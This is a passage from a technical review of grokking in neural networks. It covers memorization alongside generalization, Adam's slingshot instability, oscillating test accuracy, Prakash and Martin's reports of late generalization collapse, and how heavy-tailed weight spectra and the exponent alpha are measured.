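| 15 | Full inversion | About 65% | 100% |
| 20 | Forgetting | About 65%, then falls to guessing | 100%, then falls to guessing |

In coexistence, the network learns the rule and also memorizes the mislabelled pairs. In "inversion", test accuracy is higher than training accuracy because the network gives the true sum for some or all of the mislabelled pairs, and these answers count as errors. With regularization, Doshi and colleagues saw the network first fit its training labels and grok, then unlearn the wrong labels while keeping the rule. Training accuracy dropped suddenly from 100% to about 65% during this unlearning.

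Doshi and colleagues also located the two parts inside the network. Units that take part in the rotation mechanism have weights that rise and fall regularly as the input number increases. To measure this regularity, the researchers split each unit's weights into frequencies and scored how strongly a few frequencies dominate. The score is close to 1 for a single pure wave and close to 1/97 for weights spread evenly over all frequencies. In the coexistence state, the units fell into two groups, one with high scores and one with low.

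They then removed units one at a time. When they started with the least regular units, accuracy on the mislabelled pairs fell while test accuracy stayed high. When they started with the most regular, test accuracy fell and the network still reproduced the wrong labels. Removing units gives stronger evidence for separate mechanisms than splitting up the logits, because it tests how the network performs without each part.

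The scores for individual mislabelled pairs also show this competition, with one peak at the true sum and another at the wrong label. Without weight decay, the wrong label scores higher. At a weight decay of 5 the two scores are similar, and at 15 the wrong label's score is strongly suppressed. Weight decay removes memorized exceptions here even though this raises the training loss, presumably because the reduction in loss from storing them is too small to justify the extra weight they require.

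Memorization is compatible with perfect test accuracy in this experiment, but it reduces test accuracy in semi-grokking. The difference depends on how strongly the memorized part affects unseen examples. In the toy model of Varma and colleagues, it produces wrong answers with high confidence on those examples, whereas in the coexistence state it mostly changes the answers to the pairs it has stored. Detecting memorization in a network's weights therefore doesn't by itself show that the network has stopped generalizing.

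Doshi and colleagues found almost the same pattern with modular multiplication, and weight decay also led to full inversion on MNIST. With the more common cross-entropy loss, inversion on modular addition occurred only in a narrow range of weight decay. The main runs were short, so they show that a rule and its exceptions can fit in one network, but not that the mixture would last for millions of steps.

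In the forgetting state, a network stops generalizing even though the data hasn't changed, but this isn't anti-grokking, because training accuracy collapses too. Weight decay shrinks the weights until the solution is lost. Doshi and colleagues saw this only in networks that had grokked. They suggest that the gradients counteracting weight decay become weaker near a generalizing solution, so very strong weight decay can overcome them. Forgetting didn't occur with the cross-entropy loss or with ReLU, a common alternative to squaring, and it required an adaptive optimizer such as Adam.

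### The slingshot cycle

Adaptive optimizers can also make a trained network unstable without weight decay. Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, trained a two-layer transformer with about 450,000 weights on modular division. It reached high training accuracy at around step 300, but its accuracy on unseen problems began to improve only after step 100,000. In between, training repeatedly went through the same cycle.

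The cycle begins once the network answers every training example correctly. Larger logits still lower the loss, so the last layer's weights grow quickly, while the features, which are the values that earlier layers pass to the last one, hardly change. Then the training loss spikes, and the network gets some training examples wrong. The features change rapidly, the last layer's weights stop growing, and the loss fluctuates before the network settles. After a while, the last layer's weights start to grow again.

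The instability comes from the way Adam sets the size of its steps. It keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and changes the weight by

step = −learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient holds steady at some value g, then m is g and √v is the size of g, so they nearly cancel. The step is then about as large as the learning rate, however small the gradient is.

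With a learning rate of 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸, the values Thilak and colleagues used, Adam takes a step of 0.00099 for a steady gradient of 0.000001. Plain gradient descent would take a step of 0.000000001, about a million times smaller. Adam can therefore keep moving the weights at almost full speed when the loss is nearly zero. The step shrinks noticeably only when the gradient falls to about the size of ε. Raising ε to 10⁻⁵ would cut the step in this example to 0.00009.

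In a narrow valley of the loss, steps of nearly constant size can overshoot the bottom and land higher up on the other side, where the gradient is larger and may point in a new direction. Thilak and colleagues analyzed this for a simple bowl-shaped loss and a simplified version of Adam. Convergence is guaranteed if the curvature (how sharply the bowl bends) is below 2ε divided by the learning rate. With their settings, the limit is 0.00002, compared with 2,000 for plain gradient descent. Exceeding Adam's limit removes the guarantee but doesn't make a slingshot certain.

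Their results are consistent with this account. The curvature along the direction of training peaked briefly each time the last layer stopped growing. Smaller values of ε produced more cycles and earlier grokking, while the network with ε = 10⁻⁵ hadn't generalized after 500,000 steps. They found slingshots with Adam and the related optimizers AdamW and RMSProp, but not with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is plain gradient descent on small random batches of examples.

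Thilak and colleagues conclude that, without explicit regularization, grokking happens almost exclusively at the onset of slingshots. That may hold for transformers trained with Adam, but slingshots aren't required in general, since Gromov's networks grokked with plain gradient descent and no regularization. Varma and colleagues say that most of their networks grokked without slingshots, though with weight decay.

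### Test accuracy after grokking

Thilak and colleagues present slingshots as mainly helpful. Test accuracy typically jumps when a cycle reaches its unstable phase, and networks that go through the cycles tend to generalize better. But the disturbance is strong enough to make a network fail on examples it had already learned, so the same change of features that helps a memorizing network find a general rule might temporarily damage the rule in a network that already has one. Measuring this requires tracking test accuracy through later cycles, after it has already reached a high level.

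Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Progress Measures* that test accuracy on modular arithmetic "fluctuates violently" as they add layers to a transformer. Throughout these fluctuations, the average distance between the network's internal representations of neighboring numbers, such as 41 and 42, fell steadily. In their one-layer networks, this distance falls together with the test loss.

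Gu and colleagues propose that the swings occur because extra layers divide the space of internal codes into more and smaller regions, each belonging to one answer, so that small changes in training move test examples in and out of the right region. They regard the swings as a full demonstration of this, but they don't measure the regions or test whether an unstable optimizer causes the swings. The steady fall in distance is also weak evidence that the solution remains intact, because the distance covers only the network's input codes and would halve if weight decay halved all of them without changing their arrangement.

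They found smaller variations in one-layer transformers when they left a block of the addition table out of the training set. In one case, they withheld every pair in which both numbers were 30 or less, then trained on 30% of the remaining pairs. Test accuracy reached 99.04% and later fell as low as 91.27%. With a block that went up to 50, the highest and lowest values were 77.39% and 66.02%. Over the ten arrangements in which grokking occurred, the gap between the highest and lowest values ranged from about 2 to 16 percentage points. We can't tell from these figures whether accuracy dipped once or repeatedly, or how long it took to recover.

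Gu and colleagues also found that network size affected test accuracy. For addition modulo 43, accuracy fluctuated around 0.7 when the network represented each number by 128 values, but eventually reached 0.99 with 512. They caution that such results depend heavily on which examples are in the training set and may be hard to reproduce.

### What an oscillating curve could mean

A test curve that falls and recovers has at least three possible explanations. The network may be switching between memorized answers and the general rule. Something may briefly disrupt the rule without replacing it. Or the curve may move because the test set is small, even though the network is hardly changing.

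| Measurement | Switching between mechanisms | Brief disruption | Noise in a small test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of each mechanism | One rises as the other falls | The rule weakens and returns, with no lasting rise in memorization | Little change |
| Training loss | Can stay low throughout | Often spikes during the dip | No matching spike |
| Accuracy on a much larger test set | Swings just as much | Swings just as much | Swings much less |

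Noise is the easiest explanation to rule out. If a network's true accuracy is 90%, a random test set of 100 examples typically gives a result off by about 3 percentage points, and one of 10,000 examples by about 0.3. On modular addition, researchers usually test every pair left out of training, so there is no larger population to sample from. When Gu and colleagues withheld the block up to 30, the test set contained almost 6,900 pairs. The fall from 99.04% to 91.27% therefore means more than 500 additional wrong answers, far too many to attribute to a small test set.

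A small change in the network can cause a large change in accuracy if the highest output scores are nearly tied on many examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether the internal mechanism has changed whenever a noisy or threshold-based measure jumps.

*Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) describes a test that keeps a network's weights fixed and runs the test set 100 times, switching off a random 30% of the units in the added dropout layers each time. The spread of the accuracies was negligible while the network only memorized and rose rapidly when it began to generalize. Early in that rise, switching off even a few units changed the predictions, but the network became less sensitive as it continued to generalize. The experiment followed networks around the onset of grokking. The same test could also be applied to the peaks and dips of an oscillating run,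 to show whether the network's answers are fragile even when its accuracy is high.

Real switching is harder to establish. Gradient descent with small enough steps on fixed data only lowers the total loss, so it shouldn't move a network back and forth between the same two states. Switching would need another cause, such as the random choice of examples at each step or an unstable optimizer. To test for it, researchers could save copies of the network during each rise and fall, then apply the logit measurement of Varma and colleagues to them or remove units as Doshi and colleagues did. If the network is switching, its wrong answers during a dip should come from the memorizing part.

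Researchers could test whether the optimizer causes a dip by saving a network shortly before the dip and continuing to train two copies, one with the same settings and one with a larger ε. If only the copy with the same settings dips, the optimizer is responsible. Thilak and colleagues compared values of ε across whole training runs. The choice of ε also affected whether the networks grokked at all, so their comparison doesn't isolate its effect after grokking.

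None of these studies combines the measurements on a run that repeatedly loses and regains generalization. Varma and colleagues tracked the two circuits through an ordinary grokking run, but for their detailed semi-grokking run they plotted only accuracy, loss and the size of the weights. Thilak and colleagues measured the last layer, the features and the curvature, so disruption by the optimizer is a good explanation for the spikes in training loss, but they didn't measure the rule separately from memorized answers. Real switching back and forth between the two mechanisms is therefore possible, but none of these studies has demonstrated it.

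Little research from 2025 and 2026 appears to address repeated loss and recovery. The swings that Gu and colleagues report are the closest case, while Prakash and Martin describe a late decline without a cycle of recovery. Manir and Rupa attribute the wide spread in their transformers' grokking delays (30,000 to 76,000 steps) to slingshots, but they don't show any cycles. In the two transformer runs where they recorded the overall size of the weights, it fell quickly and then leveled off. They recorded it only every 2,000 steps and didn't report the last layer separately, so they could have missed short cycles. Their long stable run used SGD, which is consistent with the absence of slingshots under that optimizer, but one run can't show that SGD was the reason for the stability.

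## Anti-grokking: reported collapse on unchanged data

The published evidence for anti-grokking comes from three papers by Hari Prakash and Charles Martin. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (Prakash and Martin, 2025) reported the effect in a network trained on MNIST. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* added modular addition in February 2026, and *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) added a small language model three months later. The main MNIST experiment is the same in all three papers, so it counts as one result.

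Prakash and Martin are mainly interested in measurements of a network's weights that might reveal overfitting without test data. They use the training runs to test those measurements, which may be why the papers describe some runs only briefly.

### The MNIST network

Prakash and Martin adapted the MNIST setup of Liu and colleagues. Their network had three layers of weights, with 200 units in each hidden layer, and they multiplied its default initial weights by 8. They trained it on 1,000 images, 100 of each digit, and tested it on the standard 10,000 test images. They used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0005, a squared-error loss and no weight decay. Each step used 200 images, so the full run of 10 million steps went through the training set two million times.

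Training accuracy rose sharply at around step 100 and levelled off near 100% between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Test accuracy then rose, peaked near step 1,000,000 and fell to about 50% by the end of the run. The fall is far too large to be noise in a test set of 10,000 images. The overall size of the weights grew throughout.

The collapse may have been gradual, since accuracy had nine million steps to fall, nine times as long as the network took to reach its peak. The run ends there, so we don't know whether accuracy would have kept falling, levelled off or recovered.

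Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that grokking tasks without regularization push networks to a point where rounding errors corrupt the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. This particular numerical fault can't explain the fall on MNIST, because Prakash and Martin calculated with 64-bit numbers, which carry about twice as many digits as the usual 32-bit ones, and used a squared-error loss, which doesn't need a softmax.

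In the February 2026 paper, Prakash and Martin also gave results for a multiplier of 4 instead of 8. They averaged over the checkpoints (saved copies of the network) within each phase.

| Phase | Steps | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-grokking | 100 to 50,000 | 73.0% | 49.3% | 17.5 |
| Grokking | 50,000 to 500,000 | 100% | 88.8% | 16.8 |
| Anti-grokking | After 500,000 | 100% | 61.8% | 27.6 |

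The fall from 88.8% to 61.8% means about 2,700 more wrong answers on the 10,000 test images. The averages don't show how long grokking took after the network fitted its training set, because the first row's training accuracy of 73% means that it includes some checkpoints from before that fit.

It is also unclear what Prakash and Martin multiplied by 4. The February paper describes this as a change to the rescaling factor, which suggests a new training run. In May, they described the same numbers as coming from a "perturbed version of the MLP checkpoints", which suggests they rescaled already trained networks. A new run seems more likely, because rescaling saved networks couldn't move the start of the decline from step 1,000,000 to step 500,000. But the weight norms don't fit a multiplier of 4. Default initial weights in a network of this shape have a norm of about 12, so multiplying them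 by 4 should give about 47, but the early checkpoints have a norm of 17.5.

### The effect of weight decay

Prakash and Martin repeated the main MNIST experiment with a weight decay of 0.01. Test accuracy dipped slightly after grokking and then stayed near its peak for a long stretch of training. The weights shrank or settled at a stable size instead of growing. Only the weight decay differed between the two runs, so this comparison is the best evidence in the three papers about what the fall in accuracy depends on.

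A weight decay of 0.01 is strong regularization over ten million steps, even though it is much smaller than the value of 1 that Nanda and colleagues used. At every step, AdamW shrinks each weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay, here five parts in a million. A weight that no gradient opposes would lose about 63% of its size every 200,000 steps, and the full run is fifty times that long. The result also suggests that a slow process drives the decline, since such a small shrinkage per step is enough to prevent most of it.

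The experiment tested only one nonzero value of weight decay, so it can't show how much a network needs, or whether a weaker setting would prevent the collapse or only delay it. Prakash and Martin point out that the circuit efficiency theory of Varma and colleagues assumes weight decay, so it doesn't cover the main run, which used none.

Prakash and Martin compare their result with earlier work by Satvik Golechha, who saw networks grok without weight decay while their weights grew but didn't report a later collapse. They attribute the difference to the length of training. That is plausible, since their own network would have looked successful if they had stopped at step 1,000,000, but it remains a guess until someone continues a run like Golechha's.

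### The modular addition network

Prakash and Martin also trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using the same modulus and main model dimensions as Nanda and colleagues. Training accuracy was 100% in all three phases. Test accuracy averaged 0.40 before grokking, 0.97 during the grokking phase and 0.68 in the anti-grokking phase. In a separate analysis of one checkpoint from each phase, test accuracies were 0.13, 1.0 and 0.60.

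In both papers that include this experiment, Prakash and Martin list the network's dimensions but not its weight decay, its number of training steps or the share of pairs they trained on. These omissions make the result harder to interpret. For training length, they give only a general figure of "up to 10⁷ steps" for their experiments on both tasks. They say the scripts supplied with the May paper contain the exact settings.

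Prakash and Martin don't report the weight decay for this experiment, but they describe it as a reproduction of the one by Nanda and colleagues, who used a weight decay of 1. If they kept that value, the network lost accuracy under much stronger weight decay than the MNIST control used, and weight decay would not generally prevent the collapse. If they switched it off, the collapse would agree with the MNIST result, but the grokking would need an explanation, because Nanda and colleagues didn't see grokking in this set-up without regularization.

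Indirect evidence favors weak or absent weight decay. Based on the figures in the February paper, the part of the network's scores that follows the addition rule was almost nine times as large in the collapsed checkpoint as in the grokked one. Strong weight decay normally limits such growth, because larger scores need larger weights. A small value of wd, enough for grokking but not for long-term stability, would fit both observations. So would training with weight decay until the network grokked and then continuing without it, though Prakash and Martin don't mention such a switch.

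### A language model that combines facts

The third experiment tests whether a small language model can combine two facts into a new one. For example, a model that has learned that Anna's teacher is Ben and that Ben's home town is Oslo should be able to name the home town of Anna's teacher. Prakash and Martin took the task from Wang, Yue and colleagues, who generate the facts at random and use invented symbols in place of real names.

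The data contain 40,000 single facts, 20 about each of 2,000 entities. The model trains on all of them, and on about 479,000 combined facts built from 95% of them. The main test uses other combined facts built from the same 95%, so to pass, the model has to apply the rule for combining facts to pairs it hasn't seen together. A harder test uses combinations of the remaining 5%, which the model sees only individually during training.

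Prakash and Martin trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer from random weights. They used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0001, a weight decay of 0.001 and 512 examples per step, and they listed a training length of 1.5 million steps. They report that test accuracy on the combined facts rose late in training and then declined, while training accuracy stayed high. They plot these accuracies without giving numbers, so the size of the decline is hard to compare with the other two experiments.

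This result doesn't conflict with the MNIST control or weaken the case that weight decay prevents anti-grokking, because the language model trained with almost no weight decay in practice. Its learning rate and weight decay were together so low that a weight with no gradient opposing the decay would have lost only about 14% of its size over the whole run. For the MNIST control, the same calculation gives fifty successive losses of 63%.

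A bigger problem is that the length of the decline is unclear. Prakash and Martin analyze what they call the first anti-grokking checkpoint, at 1.5 million steps, which is also the training length in their table of settings. If training stopped there, the anti-grokking phase contains only one checkpoint, which isn't enough to distinguish a lasting decline from a temporary dip. Otherwise, the training length in the table is wrong. They also used mixed precision, doing part of the calculation with fewer digits, so rounding errors are harder to rule out here than on MNIST.

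### How much accuracy the networks lost

| Experiment | Weight decay | Test accuracy before and after | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, initial weights × 8 | 0 | From a peak near step 1,000,000 to about 0.5 | 0.1 |
| MNIST, initial weights × 8 | 0.01 | Slight dip, then stable near the peak | 0.1 |
| MNIST, multiplier of 4 | Not stated for this run | 0.888 to 0.618 (phase averages) | 0.1 |
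| Modular addition | Not stated | 0.97 to 0.68 (phase averages); 1.0 to 0.60 (single checkpoints) | 0.009 |
| Combined facts | 0.001 | Shown only as curves | Not stated |

None of the reported accuracies is close to chance, although the February 2026 abstract implies otherwise. It is more useful to compare them with the accuracy of a network that has only memorized its training data.

On modular addition, the network scored 0.13 before grokking and 0.60 after the collapse. If Prakash and Martin trained on 30% of the pairs, as Nanda and colleagues did, memorization alone could give about 0.30, provided the network also got reversed training pairs right. On MNIST with a multiplier of 4, the network averaged 49% before grokking and 62% after the collapse. In both cases the network lost much of its ability to generalize but still generalized better than before grokking. In the abstract of the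 May paper, Prakash and Martin no longer mention chance and refer only to decreasing test accuracy, which matches the data better.

The averages may understate the final drop in accuracy because the anti-grokking phase includes checkpoints from the start of the decline, when accuracy was still high. The spread on modular addition is also wide (0.68 ± 0.11).

These spreads don't measure how much results would vary between networks. For modular addition, Prakash and Martin explain that ± refers to variation between checkpoints within a phase. Checkpoints from one run share the same starting weights and history, so even a hundred of them would show only how one network's accuracy changed over time.

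It is unclear how many networks lost accuracy. In the settings for the MNIST experiment, Prakash and Martin list one random seed, 0, for all their software. But a caption in the same paper mentions "various seeds", and in February 2026 they plotted results from a "replicate run" with an average and a spread. A robustness section added in May reports the same order of phases across the seeds they analyzed, with modest differences in when the decline began, but it doesn't give the number of seeds or the accuracy for any of them. The effect is therefore probably not limited to one seed, but the papers don't report enough to estimate how often it occurs or how much its size varies. The onset of grokking can vary greatly between runs, as Manir and Rupa showed.

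### Inside the collapsed addition network

Modular addition is the better task for testing whether the general rule has decayed or is only obscured, because researchers know what the rule looks like in a network's weights. Prakash and Martin examined the checkpoints with test accuracies of 0.13, 1.0 and 0.60.

Prakash and Martin began with the embedding, the list of 128 values that the network stores for each number. In a network that adds by rotation, these values form regular waves. The researchers split the embedding into frequencies and measured how much of its total energy (the sum of its squared values) belongs to each. They did the same for the unembedding, the weights that turn the network's final internal state into a score for each answer.

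The six strongest frequencies in all three checkpoints were 6, 16, 49, 64, 97 and 107. Frequencies k and 113 − k describe the same wave, so these six represent only three different waves (6 and 107, 16 and 97, 49 and 64). The six reported shares add up to the fraction of the energy that the three waves held.

| Weights | Before grokking | After grokking | After the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 28% | 89% | 12% |
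| Unembedding | 28% | Nearly 100% | 14% |

If the energy were spread evenly over all frequencies, the three waves would hold about 5%. So the grokked network's sharp peaks had almost disappeared after the fall, and the waves stood out even less than before grokking.

The network's output suggests the opposite. Prakash and Martin averaged the scores over all 12,769 pairs, grouping candidate answers by their distance from the correct sum. In the collapsed checkpoint, the correct answer still had the highest average score, and the three waves in these averages were about 7, 12 and 16 times as strong as in the grokked checkpoint.

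The average scores of the wrong answers also show that the rule still shaped the average output after the collapse. Memorization would raise the score of the correct answer on training pairs, but it would not be expected to arrange the scores of the wrong answers in waves. In the grokked checkpoint, the highest-scoring wrong answers were off by 37, followed by those off by 21. In the collapsed checkpoint, this order was reversed. Adding three cosine waves with the strengths that Prakash and Martin report gives the correct order in both cases, so the order changed because the relative strengths of the rule's waves changed.

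The same sum gives a rough measure of how far the rule favors the correct answer over the closest wrong one. This lead grew on average from about 22 to about 180, in the units of the network's scores, yet the collapsed network answered 40% of the test pairs incorrectly. If the rule applied equally to every pair, something else in the network would have to overcome a lead of about 180 on each pair it got wrong. This supports the view that interference has obscured the rule and has grown even faster than the rule.

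The weights can be read in the same way, since a wave's share of the energy can fall either because the wave weakens or because everything around it grows. Prakash and Martin also examined the keys, the vectors an attention head uses to determine how much each input counts. The largest eigenvalue of the keys' correlation matrix, which measures how much they vary along their main direction, rose from about 2 or less in each head to between 94 and 124. Given this growth, the waves in the keys probably became stronger in absolute terms while their share of the total fell.

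The energy spread out in every part of the model that Prakash and Martin measured, so these figures don't show where the failure began. After the collapse, the three waves held about 14% of the energy in the keys, down from about 89% in the grokked checkpoint, and their share was nearly the same in the embedding and unembedding. Prakash and Martin argue that the keys remained tightly concentrated on the rule's frequencies while the embedding and unembedding did not, and that the failure must therefore lie outside this part of the attention mechanism. But the 98.5% share they cite is the energy in all nonzero frequencies, not just the three waves.

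The averages are also consistent with the rule still working for some numbers and failing for others. An isolated large value has its energy spread evenly over all frequencies, so if the stored values for a few numbers had grown very large, the embedding as a whole would lose its sharp peaks even though most of its entries still followed the waves. Errors would then cluster on pairs that include those few numbers. Counting the wrong answers by input number would test this.

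A more direct test would be to delete everything in the collapsed network except the three waves and then measure test accuracy again. Nanda and colleagues ran a similar test on a grokked network. If accuracy returned to nearly 100%, that would show that the rule was complete and only obscured. If it stayed near 60%, the rule itself must have been damaged on the pairs the network got wrong.

### Inside the collapsed MNIST network

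No comparable description exists of the general solution that an MNIST network learns, so Prakash and Martin looked at the patterns to which its layers respond most strongly. The first layer's pattern is an image because its inputs are pixels. It looked like random noise before grokking, a smooth ring at peak test accuracy, and something like the digit 8 after the fall. They also traced the strongest patterns of the other two layers back to the pixels, and these too came to show clear pen strokes.

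They found similar changes in individual units of the first layer. The units that contributed most to the leading patterns had noisy weights before grokking and diffuse ones at the peak, but their weights showed recognizable digit shapes after the fall. A few weights had also become extremely large in magnitude. One in the first layer reached about −14.8, while most stayed near zero.

Prakash and Martin interpret the digit shapes as memorized examples or prototypes from the training set. However, they identify the shapes by eye, and a digit-shaped pattern doesn't necessarily indicate memorization. A simple classifier can recognize new digits fairly well by comparing each image with the average image of each digit, and its weights would look like digits too. Comparing the patterns with each of the 1,000 training images would help test for memorization, because a memorized image should match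 one of them much more closely than it matches unseen images of the same digit.

In May, Prakash and Martin tested the collapsed network on images without digit shapes. They randomly shuffled the pixels of each test image, which destroys the digit's shape but keeps the same brightness values. The network put most of the shuffled images into a few classes, mainly 5. They then fed it random noise with the same average brightness and variation as MNIST, and it classified almost all of it as 5, with nearly constant confidence. They conclude that the network had come to rely on an image's overall magnitude rather than the digit's shape.

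That conclusion seems too strong in general. A network that ignored shape altogether could not classify half of the real test images correctly, and Prakash and Martin note that its predictions on real digits were still partly structured. A classifier must also assign noise to some class, so a constant prediction might reflect only a default class. Running the same probes on the network at its peak would show whether the preference for 5 appeared during the decline. The results also fit a more modest explanation, that a strong bias towards one class competes with a weaker but working response to shape.

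An intervention on the weights supports this account. Prakash and Martin used spectral measurements to identify a direction in the first layer, then replaced it with a random direction of matching size. The bias towards 5 became much weaker, so the original direction was causing at least some of the wrong answers. When they removed such a direction and continued training, it typically came back.

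But removing the suspect directions did not generally restore the lost accuracy. Replacing most of them either reduced test accuracy further, often along with training accuracy, or made little difference, and only sometimes improved accuracy slightly. If the general solution had been intact and merely masked by separate interference, removing that interference should have helped more. In the MNIST network, the harmful and useful directions seem to have become entangled, so the case that the general solution survived is weaker there than for modular addition.

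For both tasks, researchers could gather further evidence by switching on weight decay in a collapsed network and counting the steps until its test accuracy returns. If the network still contains most of its general solution, it should recover in far fewer steps than a new network needs to grok.

### Replication

As of October 2026, no other group appears to have published an attempt to repeat the experiments. The first paper was a workshop paper at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, whose website also lists Prakash and Martin's work on overfitting. Martin developed WeightWatcher, the software that all three papers use to analyze the weights, so the group that discovered the effect also has an interest in the method they use the effect to demonstrate. This makes an independent check more valuable, though it is no reason to doubt the accuracy curves.

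Other researchers have cited the result without testing it. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) discusses the MNIST experiment, but its own runs stop at 50,000 steps, too early to show a decline like the one Prakash and Martin report. The paper proposes a test based on its prediction that the collapse should show hysteresis, meaning that a network's state depends on the path that led to it. Training for longer and reducing the weight decay should then take the network along different paths, with an abrupt jump in a measure of how evenly its weights use the available directions.

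Earlier long runs don't settle the question either. The longest ones used weight decay, including the semi-grokking run that Varma and colleagues followed for at least 32 million steps and Manir and Rupa's stable run. Thilak and colleagues trained without weight decay, but for far fewer than ten million steps.

Most public runs stop even sooner. 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition* contains checkpoints from two complete runs. One uses the same modulus as Nanda and colleagues, 113, and stops at 40,000 passes through the data, after the network has generalized. Anyone continuing such a run would also need the optimizer's state, because restarting AdamW without its running averages would disturb the training.

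A replication on MNIST would take little compute. Prakash and Martin's run of ten million steps took about 11 hours on one modest graphics card, including the time spent saving measurements. Running ten seeds without weight decay and ten with it would take about nine days on the same card. That would be enough to show whether the decline is common and whether it reliably disappears with weight decay.

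## How heavy-tailed weight spectra are measured

Prakash and Martin use two measurements of a network's weights to look for overfitting. The first, alpha, describes how quickly a layer's largest eigenvalues become rarer as their size increases. The second counts correlation traps, which are eigenvalues that remain unusually large after the layer's weights are randomly shuffled. Both measurements start with the same calculation on each layer.

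### From a weight matrix to its eigenvalues

A layer's weights form a rectangular table, or matrix, W. Let N be the length of its longer side and M the length of its shorter one, so that W has N rows and M columns and the ratio Q = N/M is at least 1. The first layer of the MNIST network connects 784 pixels to 200 units, which gives N = 784, M = 200 and Q = 3.92. The calculation uses the M × M matrix

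X = WᵀW / N

Each entry of X is calculated from two columns of W by multiplying them row by row and averaging the products. A diagonal entry uses the same column twice, so it equals that column's average squared weight. The other entries are close to zero when the two columns are unrelated and larger when they are similar.

The eigenvalues of X summarize these comparisons. X has M directions, called eigenvectors, that it stretches or shrinks without turning, and each eigenvalue λ is the factor by which it scales one eigenvector. A large eigenvalue usually means many columns share a pattern. The average eigenvalue equals the average squared weight in the layer, so for a given average squared weight, the other eigenvalues must be smaller if a few are very large.

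Two 200 × 200 matrices show the difference. If every weight is 1, all the columns are identical, and X has one eigenvalue of 200 and 199 eigenvalues of zero. If each weight is randomly 1 or −1, the eigenvalues spread out between 0 and about 4. Both matrices have weights of size 1 and an average eigenvalue of 1, so the spectra differ only because of the pattern of signs.

The empirical spectral density is the distribution of a layer's eigenvalues, in effect a histogram of them.

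### What a random matrix looks like

To tell whether a large eigenvalue means anything, we need to know what the histogram would look like for a matrix with no structure. The Marchenko–Pastur law answers this for large matrices whose entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ². All the eigenvalues then fall between two edges:

λ₋ = σ²(1 − Q^(−1/2))² and λ₊ = σ²(1 + Q^(−1/2))²

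Between the edges, the density of eigenvalues is

ρ(λ) = Q √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πσ²λ)

and outside them it is zero.

The eigenvalues spread out around σ² because unrelated columns of finite length still resemble each other slightly by chance, and a matrix with many columns has many of these resemblances. They are weaker between longer columns, so the range of eigenvalues narrows as Q grows. It runs from 0 to 4σ² for a square matrix, from 0.24σ² to 2.27σ² for the first MNIST layer, and from 0.81σ² to 1.21σ² when Q = 100.

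The random numbers don't have to follow a bell curve. Weights drawn uniformly from an interval, as in the default initialization of the MNIST network, give the same edges. The law is exact only for infinitely large matrices. In a finite matrix, the largest eigenvalue fluctuates around the upper edge. These Tracy–Widom fluctuations have a relative size on the order of M^(−2/3), or a few percent for M = 200.

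### Fitting alpha

Trained layers rarely follow this law. Martin and Hinrichs (2025), in *SETOL*, describe a pattern from earlier studies of thousands of trained models: in the best-performing ones, the histogram has no sharp upper edge but a long tail of large eigenvalues. Above some starting point λ_min, the tail roughly follows a power law,

ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−alpha)

A smaller alpha means a heavier tail, with more very large eigenvalues. Each time λ doubles, the number of eigenvalues above λ falls to a half if alpha is 2 and to a quarter if alpha is 3.

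To estimate alpha from the n eigenvalues in the tail, Prakash and Martin use the maximum-likelihood method of Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, which picks the alpha that makes the observed eigenvalues most probable. For a power law that starts at λ_min, the log-likelihood is

n ln(alpha − 1) − n ln λ_min − alpha × Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min)

Setting its derivative with respect to alpha to zero gives

alpha = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min)

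Suppose the tail consists of the eigenvalues 1, 2, 4 and 8, with λ_min = 1. Their logarithms are 0, 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which add up to 4.16, so alpha is 1 + 4/4.16, or about 1.96.

None of the logarithms can be negative, so this formula never gives a value below 1. Prakash and Martin report an average alpha of 0.9 for one collapsed MNIST layer, so they must have used a different fit. It may have been a truncated power law, which adds a cut-off at the top. Martin and Hinrichs say this sometimes fits a layer better.

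The starting point λ_min has to come from the data as well. The method tries different eigenvalues as the start of the tail and fits alpha for each. It then measures the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the share of eigenvalues that the fitted curve puts below any point and the share actually below it. The start with the smallest gap wins. In the example, this is 1:

| Start of the tail | Eigenvalues in the tail | Alpha | Largest gap |
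|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1.96 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 8 | 2.44 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 4, 8 | 3.89 | 0.50 |

Leaving out one eigenvalue raises alpha from just below 2 to well above it. Four eigenvalues are far too few for a real fit, but the choice of λ_min matters in larger layers too. Martin and Hinrichs show a layer from a well-trained image classifier in which two values of λ_min fit almost equally well, and say such near-ties are not uncommon. They also suspect that a group that found no power laws in trained networks did not estimate alpha and λ_min together.

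Some spectra have no distinct tail. Prakash and Martin found that the whole histogram of the embedding spectrum in their modular-addition network followed a power law, with a second power law fitted to its upper end. They say this makes it very hard to fit the tail reliably.

### How precise alpha is

Even with the right λ_min, an alpha based on few eigenvalues is imprecise. The usual formula for its standard error is

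(alpha − 1) / √n

With 20 eigenvalues in the tail and a true alpha of 2, the standard error is about 0.22, so roughly 95% of estimates would fall between 1.55 and 2.45. An estimate of 1.8 from such a layer is less than one standard error from 2, so it can't show that the true value is below 2. An estimate of 1.3 would be much better evidence that it is.

The standard error falls slowly as the number of tail eigenvalues grows. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 400 of them, but a layer 200 units wide has only 200 eigenvalues. Even if all of those were in the tail, the standard error would be 0.07. The last layer of the MNIST network has ten outputs and so only ten eigenvalues.

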